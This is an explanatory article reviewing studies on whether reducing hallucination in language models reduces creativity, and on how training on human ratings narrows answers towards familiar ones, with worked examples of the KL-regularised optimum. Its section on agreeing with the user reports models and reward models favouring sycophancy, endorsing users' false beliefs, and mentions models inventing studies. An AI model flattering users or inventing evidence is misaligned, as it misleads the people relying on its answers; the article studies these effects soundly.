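Banerjee and colleagues had expected all three methods to suppress creativity. Instead, Chain of Verification mostly raised "divergent" scores, which measure novelty or variety. The largest gain was about 12.5 per cent, for the smallest Llama model on the programming test. Most other gains were between 2 and 8 per cent, and some of Mistral 7B's programming scores rose while others fell. DoLa mostly lowered divergent scores, by up to about 8 per cent for the smallest Llama model's stories and by 3 per cent or less elsewhere. Retrieval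 had no consistent effect. "Convergent" scores, which depend on meeting the task's requirements, changed little under any method.

The divergent scores need careful reading because neither of them requires a good answer. For a program, the score is:

divergent score = techniques that no human solution used ÷ all techniques in the program

If a program uses four techniques and one of them appears in none of the roughly 30 human solutions, it scores 0.25 for novelty, even if it crashes. The convergent score accounts for whether programs pass their tests, but it is averaged separately over all programs. That score stayed level, so the extra novelty didn't come with more failures overall, but it could still have occurred mainly in the programs that failed.

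For stories, the divergent score measures only repetition. It is the product of the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that are distinct. "The seal rang the bell and the seal rang the bell" has 6 distinct two-word sequences out of 10, 6 three-word out of 9 and 6 four-word out of 8, so it scores 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.3. Eleven different words in random order would score 1.

Banerjee and colleagues also don't report whether the methods reduced hallucination in these tasks, which is a more basic gap. Their results show how novelty changes when a developer applies a method known for reducing hallucination, but not necessarily how it changes when hallucination falls. The finding on retrieval is weaker still, because the search may have found nothing useful. The programming problems were embedded in short stories, while the documents were mostly tutorials and technical references.

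They attribute DoLa's effect to its subtracting the scores of early layers, which they think contribute to creativity. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its program would be novel, and activity in the early layers predicted this best. When they strengthened the five most predictive layers and weakened the five least predictive, divergent scores rose for the Llama and Qwen models they tested, while convergent scores held steady. This suggests that developers can increase novelty without losing correctness, at least in code. Glazer and colleagues' published examples come from parts in layers 10 to 17, near the middle of their models. The two teams may be using the same term for different things, since Glazer's team measured surprising stories and the other measured unusual programming techniques.

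### Randomness raises both

Developers can also make a model's answers more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that makes it choose less likely words more often. In *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025), He, Zhang and Cheng tested how this affects creativity and hallucination in four Llama models. They used 856 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, each with at least three accepted answers. They asked each question 50 times at each of many layers, using a technique that lets a model answer before the text has passed through all its layers.

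He and colleagues measure hallucination as the share of answers that are wrong, and creativity as the number of different correct answers. A program decides which answers mean the same thing. If 30 of 50 answers are wrong and the other 20 have three distinct meanings between them, hallucination is 0.6 and creativity is 3. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, both scores rose. They conclude that creativity comes with hallucination.

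This measure at least requires a correct answer, unlike the divergent scores in Banerjee's study, but it captures a very limited kind of creativity. Several accepted answers to a trivia question may just be different names for the same thing. One question in Glazer's study asked which canal joins the North Sea at Brunsbüttel. A model that answered "Kiel Canal" once and "Nord-Ostsee-Kanal" the next time could count as more creative than one that always used the English name. He and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't fully capture originality or apply to open-ended tasks.

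The link with temperature can also be explained without a special connection between creativity and falsehood. Raising the temperature makes a model's choices more random, which produces a wider variety of both right and wrong answers.

He et al. found that larger models scored higher on both measures, but the models also differed in age, since the largest was from the Llama 2 family and the smallest from the newer Llama 3.2. When the two scores were weighted equally, the layer with the best balance was layer 8 of 32 in one model and layer 4 of 40 in another, but layer 30 in Llama 3-8B. Taking answers from an early layer is therefore not a general way to get variety without errors.

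### Original ideas and mistaken ones

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, used tasks much closer to what people mean by creativity. They wrote 100 requests for new ideas in ten scientific fields, such as an artificial skin based on tissue engineering or a way to reduce urban flooding. Each of six models answered every request ten times, using at most 70 tokens per answer. Two model judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value, and marked whether it contained a hallucination.

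Yang and colleagues call an answer an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. A "defective hallucination" contains factual errors, contradicts scientific principles or fails to address the problem. They compared three prompts. The strict prompt told the model to ground its idea in current science and to avoid contradictions or vagueness. The looser prompt dropped these two requirements, but both prompts asked for new and valuable ideas and warned against unsupported speculation. The third prompt added reference material to the strict one. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 answers in each category.

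| Model | Intelligent: strict | Intelligent: looser | Intelligent: with references | Defective: strict | Defective: looser | Defective: with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6 | 71.1 | 49.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 18.6 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.9 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0 | 10.4 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
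| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

With the looser prompt, every model produced more intelligent hallucinations and fewer defective ones. Adding references lowered both rates, as did reducing the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 in the five models that allowed it. Yang and colleagues describe the relationship as nonlinear. The two rates can move together or in opposite directions, depending on what the developer changes.

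The term "intelligent hallucination" is misleading because the scoring rule doesn't require anything to be false, so a sound, original and useful proposal qualifies. One example from Yang and colleagues is a drug that would act on two kinds of receptor in the brain to steady the transition between sleep and waking. Their reviewer calls it theoretically feasible but beyond current pharmacology, which makes it an untested idea, like the hypothesis about the swifts. Yang and colleagues also cite "hallucinated" proteins that worked in laboratory tests, but these were valid designs too, not errors that happened to be useful.

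Setting the label aside, the results suggest that asking for bolder ideas need not produce more mistaken ones. But the defective rates are small, and GPT-4o's improvement was from 13 answers to 5. The study's combined score also treats "intelligent" and "defective" as exclusive categories, so an answer that was both original and wrong could be left out of the defective count because the judges labelled it "intelligent". The looser prompt also lowered the average feasibility rating for every model. In a check of 600 answers about artificial intelligence, human reviewers agreed with 85.4 per cent of the judges' "intelligent" labels and 95.7 per cent of their "defective" ones.

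### Whether hallucinations make better stories

A milder defence of hallucination is that false answers may have qualities that true ones lack. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confabulation* that models, like people, fill gaps in their information with stories, and that this has value for communication. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to estimate the probability that a text is a story, which they call its narrativity, and applied it to three existing dialogue datasets with labelled replies.

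Hallucinated replies had higher average narrativity in all three collections. In the largest, FaithDial, the averages were 0.620 for hallucinated replies and 0.518 for truthful ones. In BEGIN they were 0.658 and 0.561. In HaluEval, which contains 10,000 hallucinated replies by ChatGPT and 10,000 correct ones, the averages were closer, at 0.655 and 0.638, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

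The large difference in FaithDial is weak evidence about language models, because people wrote those replies. BEGIN contains replies by both people and older models. The "truthful" groups in FaithDial also include generic and uncooperative replies, which are rarely stories, so part of the difference may come from comparing anecdotes with small talk.

Sui and colleagues also report that hallucinated text is more coherent, but their test is indirect because it relates coherence to narrativity, not to whether a text is hallucinated. Across 65,287 texts, the association is statistically clear but extremely weak, with a pseudo R² of 0.004, so narrativity explains almost none of the variation in coherence. Even a strong result would have shown only that false replies read more like stories. An anecdote might make the fabricated honeybee study more persuasive, but the student still couldn't use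 the study because it doesn't exist.

### Scoring both in the same answer

Most creativity tests reward unusual answers whether or not the task allows them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* that a clever repair using only the tools provided can therefore score the same as a program that calls a nonexistent function. Their test, Whiteboard, scores both imagination and hallucination in the same output and gives credit for invention only where the prompt permits it.

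One task asks for a story that stays consistent with a list of facts. In one list, a character named Priya can tell left from right by touch, and the marble floor has raised cracks. A model had her feel her way along the cracks to the exit, an idea that wasn't on the list but relied only on facts that were. In another story, a model had a man work out which market stall some coins came from by their weight. The list said only that he could identify coins by weight, so Whiteboard counted this as a hallucination.

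Tang and colleagues gave 80 such items to 79 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning modes off. They calculated 189 correlations between seven kinds of imagination and nine kinds of hallucination, using three versions of the scores. Of these, 23 passed strict statistical checks, and 22 of those were negative. For example, models that wrote more imaginative stories within the facts tended to add fewer unsupported details. On each of the 55 items where scores varied enough to test, the models with higher imagination scores had lower hallucination scores.

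Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination is hallucination's "antidote", which goes well beyond their evidence. Sixteen of the 22 negative results come from versions of the imagination score that penalize a model for breaking the rules of the task. One of those versions also subtracts part of the hallucination score, which would tend to make one score fall as the other rises. The remaining six results avoid this problem, but Tang and colleagues don't base any claim on them alone, because some depended on including a particular company's models.

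Capability may explain much of the rest, since a better model is likely to be better at both inventing and following rules. The overall correlation was −0.41, but adjusting for general capability shrank it to −0.09. That adjustment may be too severe, because the capability measure partly reflects imagination. In ratings by two human annotators, the correlation was only −0.14. These results are some evidence that more imaginative models don't hallucinate more, but little evidence that imagination prevents hallucination.

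The annotators also judged whether the task allowed the unsupported content they found. They accepted about a fifth of it, from 18.7 to 22.8 per cent depending on the type of hallucination. By their standard, a grader that rejected all unsupported content in these tasks would wrongly reject about a fifth of it.

### Why the results conflict

Glazer and colleagues call the trade-off a structural feature of current models, while the results from Banerjee's and Yang's teams suggest that developers can sometimes avoid it. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team changed. Raising the temperature or steering towards creativity affects every word a model writes, whatever the task, and in those experiments inventions and errors mostly rose together. Novelty rose without a matching rise in errors when teams used checking questions, which make the model review its draft, or a looser prompt,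 which changes what it is asked to write. This fits Bown's distinction between producing ideas and evaluating them, since producing more ideas adds both inventions and errors, while evaluation can remove errors and keep inventions. The distinction doesn't explain why retrieval lowered both rates in Yang's study but did little in Banerjee's.

A creative output also isn't false just because it comes from the same machinery as a hallucination. A part of the model that favours unexpected continuations could help it write about a seal that rings a fog bell and also lead it to give the wrong host for a World Cup. Only the World Cup answer would be false. The tendency does harm when the model applies it to a question that has one right answer. Glazer and colleagues suggest designs that separate creative and factual work, for instance by sending the two kinds of request through different parts of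 a model.

Their warning that reducing hallucination will also reduce creativity somewhat applies to methods that act on the shared parts or directions. Other methods don't have to change those. For example, a rule that makes a model abstain when its two answers to a factual question disagree doesn't need to run when a user asks for a story. Requests that need both invention and accuracy are harder. An answer that proposes a scientific hypothesis, for instance, may contain both a new idea and several claims about what researchers already know.

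The best test would be to apply a method that reduces hallucination to a current model, confirm that false claims became rarer, and have experts judge whether the model's new ideas were still valid and useful. None of these teams did this. Tang and colleagues scored both qualities in the same output but compared different models instead of changing one. Banerjee and colleagues changed the models but didn't measure false claims. The parish council needs to know whether the model would still suggest measuring the temperature under the slate roof, without inventing a study of swifts to support the idea.

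## Why training on human ratings favours the usual answer

Whether a model suggests measuring the temperature under the slate roof also depends on what raters preferred during its training. If raters slightly prefer more familiar explanations, training can make the unusual one very rare, even if no rater thinks it is false.

### From ratings to a trained model

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes training on human feedback in three steps. First, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then use those choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the version they started with.

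The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two rewards into a probability:

probability that a rater prefers y to y′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. Rearranging the formula shows that the difference in rewards equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60 per cent of raters prefer y, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference is ln 1.5, or 0.405.

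The last step looks for the model that maximises this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. Developers choose β, which sets the strength of the penalty. According to Slocum and colleagues, it is typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

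Without the penalty, a model could do no better than to give its highest-scoring answer every time. Even if several answers tied for the highest reward, it could always give the same one and lose nothing, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. With the penalty, the best model is one for which shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer, which gives:

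π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

In other words, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r(y)/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### How a small majority takes almost everything

Suppose the starting model gives only two explanations for the missing swifts, building noise and the slate roof, with equal probability. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the noise explanation, its reward is higher by 0.405. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds in its favour by e^4.05, or 1.5 to the tenth power. The table shows the result for several values of β.

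| β | Odds of noise to roof | Share of answers naming the roof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 | practically 0 |

The model reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the slate roof would have to start out 58 times as likely as the noise to end up equally likely.

Slocum and colleagues prove a more general result. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to the only alternative, the best model gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β). In their example, an 80–20 split at β = 0.1 leaves the minority's answer with a probability of 0.0001 per cent. They also describe a hard geometry problem for which 60 per cent of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40 per cent use another. If only the second technique works, the trained model may keep trying the first and failing.

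The proposition assumes that the reward model matches the raters' split exactly and that training reaches the best possible model. It covers two answers, though an appendix extends it to more. Developers have limited data and stop training early, so 58 to 1 is the ratio that training moves towards, and a particular chatbot's ratio may differ. The results for the usual values of β also apply only if rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

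The answer most raters prefer doesn't have to be the usual one. If 60 per cent had preferred the slate roof, the same calculation would have nearly eliminated building noise. The majority effect therefore explains why one answer displaces the others, but not why that answer is so often the familiar one.

### The starting model's head start

Part of the explanation is that familiar answers start out more likely. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare any two answers under the best possible model:

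ln(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = ln(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the two answers keep their original ratio for any value of β. Suppose a model gives an obvious correct proof 30 per cent of the time, an unusual correct proof 2 per cent of the time and wrong proofs otherwise. An automatic checker gives every correct proof a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. With a small β, the wrong proofs almost disappear, the obvious proof rises to about 94 per cent and the unusual one to about 6 per cent. The unusual proof is about three times as common as before, but the obvious proof is still 15 times as common as the unusual one.

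If the rewards differ, a weak penalty turns even a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that if two answers are equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better-rewarded answer becomes e^100 (about 10^43) times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. They conclude that concentrating on one kind of answer, known as mode collapse, is often what maximises the training objective, so better optimisation would not prevent it.

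"Designed to mode collapse" slightly overstates the case of equal rewards, in which training preserves an existing imbalance without adding to it. The formula can also favour a rare answer. In one of the paper's simulations, the usual answer had a reward of 0.75 and started out about 6.7 times as likely as a rarer answer with a reward of 1. The two become equally likely at β = 0.132, and below that value the rarer answer is more likely. Weakening the penalty by lowering β therefore favours whichever answer earns the higher reward, whether or not it is the usual one.

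Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward and argues that the penalty counteracts the collapse. The second account fits the formula better, because without any penalty nothing would stop the model from always giving the same answer. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty keeps answers both varied and close to the starting model. A developer who raises β to protect variety therefore also gets a model that has learned less from its raters.

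### The taste for familiar text

Raters may also prefer text simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* and support the idea with findings from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, to find text truer when it is easy to process, and to scrutinize information less when it fits what they already believe.

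Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that had equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under each of two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the odds in favour of the more typical one were 1.42 times as high by Llama's measure and 1.47 times as high by GLM's. If the answers are otherwise equal, the more typical one gets the higher rating about 59% of the time, which is very close to the split in the swift example. At β = 0.1, training that followed the formula exactly would turn that preference into odds of between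 33 and 47 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues express the effect on the whole range of answers by splitting the reward into the answer's real usefulness, r_true, and a bonus for typicality, α ln π_ref(y). Putting that reward into the earlier formula gives:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × e^(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, only the first factor, the starting probability raised to the power γ, distinguishes them. Suppose three equally good jokes have starting probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and γ is 2. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities gives about 66, 24 and 11 per cent. As γ grows, the probability of the most typical joke approaches 100 per cent.

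The published estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used directly in this formula because they apply to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 for the per-token average is equivalent to 0.0057 for the whole answer, so γ is about 1.06 at β = 0.1, instead of 6.7. The odds of 33 to 1 are unaffected because they come from the raters' choices.

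Answers rated equally correct may also differ in quality. The more typical answer may have been clearer or more complete, giving raters a good reason to prefer it. And the measure of typicality mostly reflects wording, so a new hypothesis in plain English could score as more typical than a cliché in contorted prose. The result is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but weaker evidence that they mark down unusual ideas.

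Zhang and colleagues found a similar tendency in four other preference datasets, where the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. They could not match those answers for correctness, so some of the gap may be because typical answers are more often right. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

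### What raters can judge

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors. A screening test measured how well applicants identified harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups, but not their expertise in the subjects they would be rating.

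OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first when collecting the training data, but told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Raters also labelled outputs yes or no for hallucination, which the paper describes as making up information in tasks such as summarisation. This definition is close to reference faithfulness, and the label had no separate category for additions that were unsupported but true.

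InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so they saw only a small part of what the model could produce. A rater choosing between an answer that mentions building noise and one that mentions the slate roof can't tell that the model mentions noise in almost all its other answers. Each rating compares the quality of one answer with another and does not reward the model for keeping a range of good ones.

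A rater also has to know, or find out, which answer is true. Suppose a rater who believes that bats are blind must choose between "Yes, bats are blind" and the true answer that they can see. The false answer is familiar, easy to read and consistent with what the rater already believes. According to the psychology research that Zhang and colleagues cite, all of these make it seem truer. The rater could settle the matter by looking it up, but that takes time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that sustained strain may change what raters reward. These are reasons to expect hurried raters to undervalue unfamiliar truths, but none of these papers measured how often this happens.

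### Agreeing with the user

Raters can also reward an answer for matching what the user believes. This encourages sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found in existing preference data that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, though that comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from ratings.

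Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. Let q be the probability that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief. Let A be the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing answers and C the average over its correcting answers. In the notation used here, their result is:

change in the probability of agreeing = q(1 − q)(A − C) / (qA + (1 − q)C)

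Agreement becomes more common if A is larger than C, and less common if A is smaller. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 0.1 more than every correcting one, which corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing answer 52.5 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, a model that initially agreed 30 per cent of the time would end up agreeing 54 per cent of the time. If it had started at 1 per cent, it would reach only 2.7 per cent. A model that already corrects the user reliably is therefore fairly safe from a small bias of this kind.

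Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, training may not make it more common, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine of ten possible corrections by 60 to 40 but loses to the tenth by 99 to 1. It wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but its reward is slightly below the average for the corrections, so training would make agreement less common. Heavy optimisation can have the reverse effect and make agreement more common if a few agreeing answers have extremely high rewards.

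Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

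The reward models therefore scored correction higher more often than agreement, but they scored agreement with the mistake higher on a large minority of prompts. The experiment can't show how much of this came from the raters, because it used finished reward models, which can make their own mistakes. Raters might prefer agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but they did not test this.

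Sycophancy biases a model towards the user's answer, whether or not it is the usual one. If the user has an eccentric theory, sycophancy can make the model endorse a claim that is both unusual and false. This makes it a separate problem from typicality bias, but when the user holds a common misconception, such as that bats are blind, both favour the misconception over the less familiar truth.

### When the usual answer deserves to win

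The usual answer is often right, and in those cases training that favours it works as intended. Some disagreement between raters is also error. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, the rate expected if every comparison split them about 84 to 16. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this is thought to be random noise. When disagreement is random, exaggerating the majority preference cancels out individual mistakes, as a majority vote does.

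A reward model can't tell whether raters disagree because some made mistakes or because some know more than others. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that standard reward models compress conflicting views into a single number. A 60–40 split between two answers could mean that everyone finds the choice hard and picks the better answer 60 per cent of the time. It could also mean that 40 per cent of raters are ornithologists who know something the others don't. Both produce a reward difference of 0.405, so the model learns the same thing from each.

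When raters are closely divided, a modest improvement in their rating can have a very large effect, because the formula amplifies the majority's preference. Suppose 40 per cent of raters prefer the true answer about bats, and giving them time to check the facts raises that to 60 per cent. At β = 0.1, and with equal starting probabilities, the true answer's share rises from 1.7 to 98.3 per cent.

Ordinary ratings don't always work against unfamiliar truths. InstructGPT's models made small but significant gains over GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, although the smallest model in the final version did slightly worse. The InstructGPT models also made up information less often in tasks based on a supplied text. OpenAI had trained them on written demonstrations before using any ratings, so the gains can't all be attributed to the ratings, but the ratings evidently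 didn't push the models back towards the misconceptions overall.

Automatic checks for mathematics and code give an unusual proof the same reward as a standard one, regardless of anyone's taste. Shapira and colleagues write that if such a reward still favours the wrong outcome, the check is badly specified. But even a correct check doesn't remove the standard proof's initial advantage. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that this kind of training often makes a model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. This is what one would expect if training strengthened the approach the model already used most and weakened others that sometimes work.

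Other kinds of training don't necessarily make a model's answers less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found that fine-tuning on example answers can leave a model's answers too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. With more examples, the variety of the model's answers came closer to that of the people who wrote the examples. Collecting more ratings wouldn't fix the problem with training on ratings, because it would only teach the reward model the raters' preferences more exactly.

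Automatic checks also don't help with the slate roof hypothesis, because no program can mark an untested hypothesis right or wrong. A fact-checker could confirm that the model labelled it as untested and invented no evidence for it, but raters would still decide whether it scores higher than the building noise answer.

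## Models compared before and after training on human feedback

The formulas for training on ratings describe an ideal result. To find out what happens to real models, researchers give the same prompts to a model before and after this training and compare how varied the answers are.

Researchers use "diversity" to mean variety in wording, in ideas or in positions, and a model can lose one without losing the others. If the parish council asked about its swifts a hundred times, a trained model might use much the same wording each time, which is mostly a matter of style. It might also vary the wording but give building noise as the cause in all hundred answers, leaving the council with no other explanation to test. And if the council asked whether a church should spend money on nest boxes, the model might give only one side of the argument.

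### Summaries of Reddit posts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early comparison using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which is now obsolete. They fine-tuned it on example summaries of Reddit posts, built a reward model from about 64,000 human choices between summaries, and then trained the fine-tuned model against that reward model. They compared the versions before and after this last step, so the results show the effect of training on human feedback, but not how far either version had moved from the base model.

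Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Kirk and colleagues measured variety in wording by counting distinct sequences of words, and variety in meaning by the average distance between numerical representations of the summaries. They also measured how often sentences from different summaries contradicted one another instead of agreeing. Training on ratings greatly reduced variety in wording and meaning, but made no meaningful difference to how often the sentences contradicted one another.

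These results are weak evidence about minority positions, because the post determines most of what a summary should contain. The less varied summaries may even be better, since GPT-4, as the judge, rated the version trained on human feedback higher, both on Reddit posts and on news articles unlike anything in its summary training. Initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, don't work well on long answers.

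They also tried strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to the formula for the best possible model, a strong enough penalty should bring back the starting model's variety. Instead, both quality and variety fell, so training doesn't always follow the formula in practice.

### Which stage removes the variety

Researchers have disagreed about which stage of training is responsible for the loss of variety in models' answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a workshop paper, distinguished variety in a model's next-word predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

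Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of diversity in more detail in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the training data and a copy of the model after every training stage. The researchers tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks and collected 16 answers to each prompt.

Two branches of the family went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning that relied on automatic checks. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without building a separate reward model. The "Think" branch learned to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The "Instruct" branch answers directly, and its examples came from a wider range of sources. A third group, "RL-Zero", went straight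 from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how much each stage changed the average distance in meaning between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93 |

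The Think branch lost most of its variety before it was trained on preference data. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the use of only two teacher models, whose answers were probably similar. The Instruct branch started from the narrowed Think model, and training on more varied examples restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety. DPO then removed much of the recovered variety.

Ratings are therefore not the only cause of uniform answers, and may not be the main one. The loss of variety during DPO also doesn't measure the taste of human raters, because GPT models judged some of the preference pairs for the Instruct branch. The branches are hard to compare with each other because they differed in their starting points as well as their data.

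In this study, the models lost variety in meaning but not in wording. The base model's 16 attempts at each story were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Over the same training, the Think branch's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Kirk's team had found that wording became less varied, but they compared two fine-tuned versions, whereas this study measured changes from the base model.

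The trained models' stories varied much less in meaning, but that doesn't necessarily mean they had fewer plots, because stories with different plots can share a style and a subject. The measure of contradiction stayed high for stories, which suggests that the trained models still wrote different ones.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. This did not restore the lost variety on any type of task, and it made the models less accurate. They conclude that developers can't fix the problem by changing only how a trained model generates its answers. This conclusion goes further than their experiment, which tested only one such change.

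### Lost variety and lost errors

Training that removes errors also makes answers less varied. Suppose a model answers the same sum 16 times, giving the right answer 9 times and seven different wrong answers. After training, it gives the right answer 15 times out of 16. Its answers vary much less, but this is an improvement because the lost variety came from errors.

OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback, made up information in 21 per cent of its answers to tasks based on a supplied text, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The raters' label didn't separate true additions from false ones, so some of the additions that training removed may have been true.

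Karouzos and colleagues measured correctness instead of invented content. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model was right 56 per cent of the time, the Instruct model 80 per cent and the Think model 93 per cent. The base model could already solve almost all of these problems in 16 attempts, so training mainly made it more reliable. The RL-Zero models, which had kept nearly all their variety, scored between 50 and 61 per cent.

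Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the lost variety was worthless, because training removes irrelevant and unhelpful text and combines points that a base model would spread over several answers. They labelled the stance of each answer to a yes-or-no question, using the label "both" for answers that gave the positive and negative sides. A model that always gave both sides would look very uniform without having dropped either position.

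Karouzos and colleagues tested Lake's explanation on tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among only the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, correct answers would have stayed as varied as before. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent of the loss of variety remained. For mathematics, 57 to 64 per cent remained, compared with 38 per cent for one set of programming problems and less than 10 per cent for another. Lake's explanation therefore accounts for more than 90 per cent of the loss on the second set of programming problems, but only 17 per cent on the instruction test.

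The loss of correct alternatives limits one way of improving accuracy, which is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, this improved the base model's accuracy by 24 per cent but the Think model's by only 0.4 per cent. On TruthfulQA, it made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often a popular misconception.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, take a different approach and count only variety that someone could use. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input but left the program's purpose to the model. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and two valid programs were different if their results differed. In its simplest form, the score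 is:

usable variety = different valid programs ÷ all programs written

Suppose a base model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, all distinct, and scores 0.25. A trained model writes 28 valid programs, 14 of them distinct, and scores 0.44. The trained model repeats itself more but still gives the user more programs to choose from.

Models trained on preferences had more usable variety than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning, although their valid programs included more duplicates. The advantage over supervised fine-tuning was large for models trained with reinforcement learning but too small to be statistically clear for those trained with DPO.

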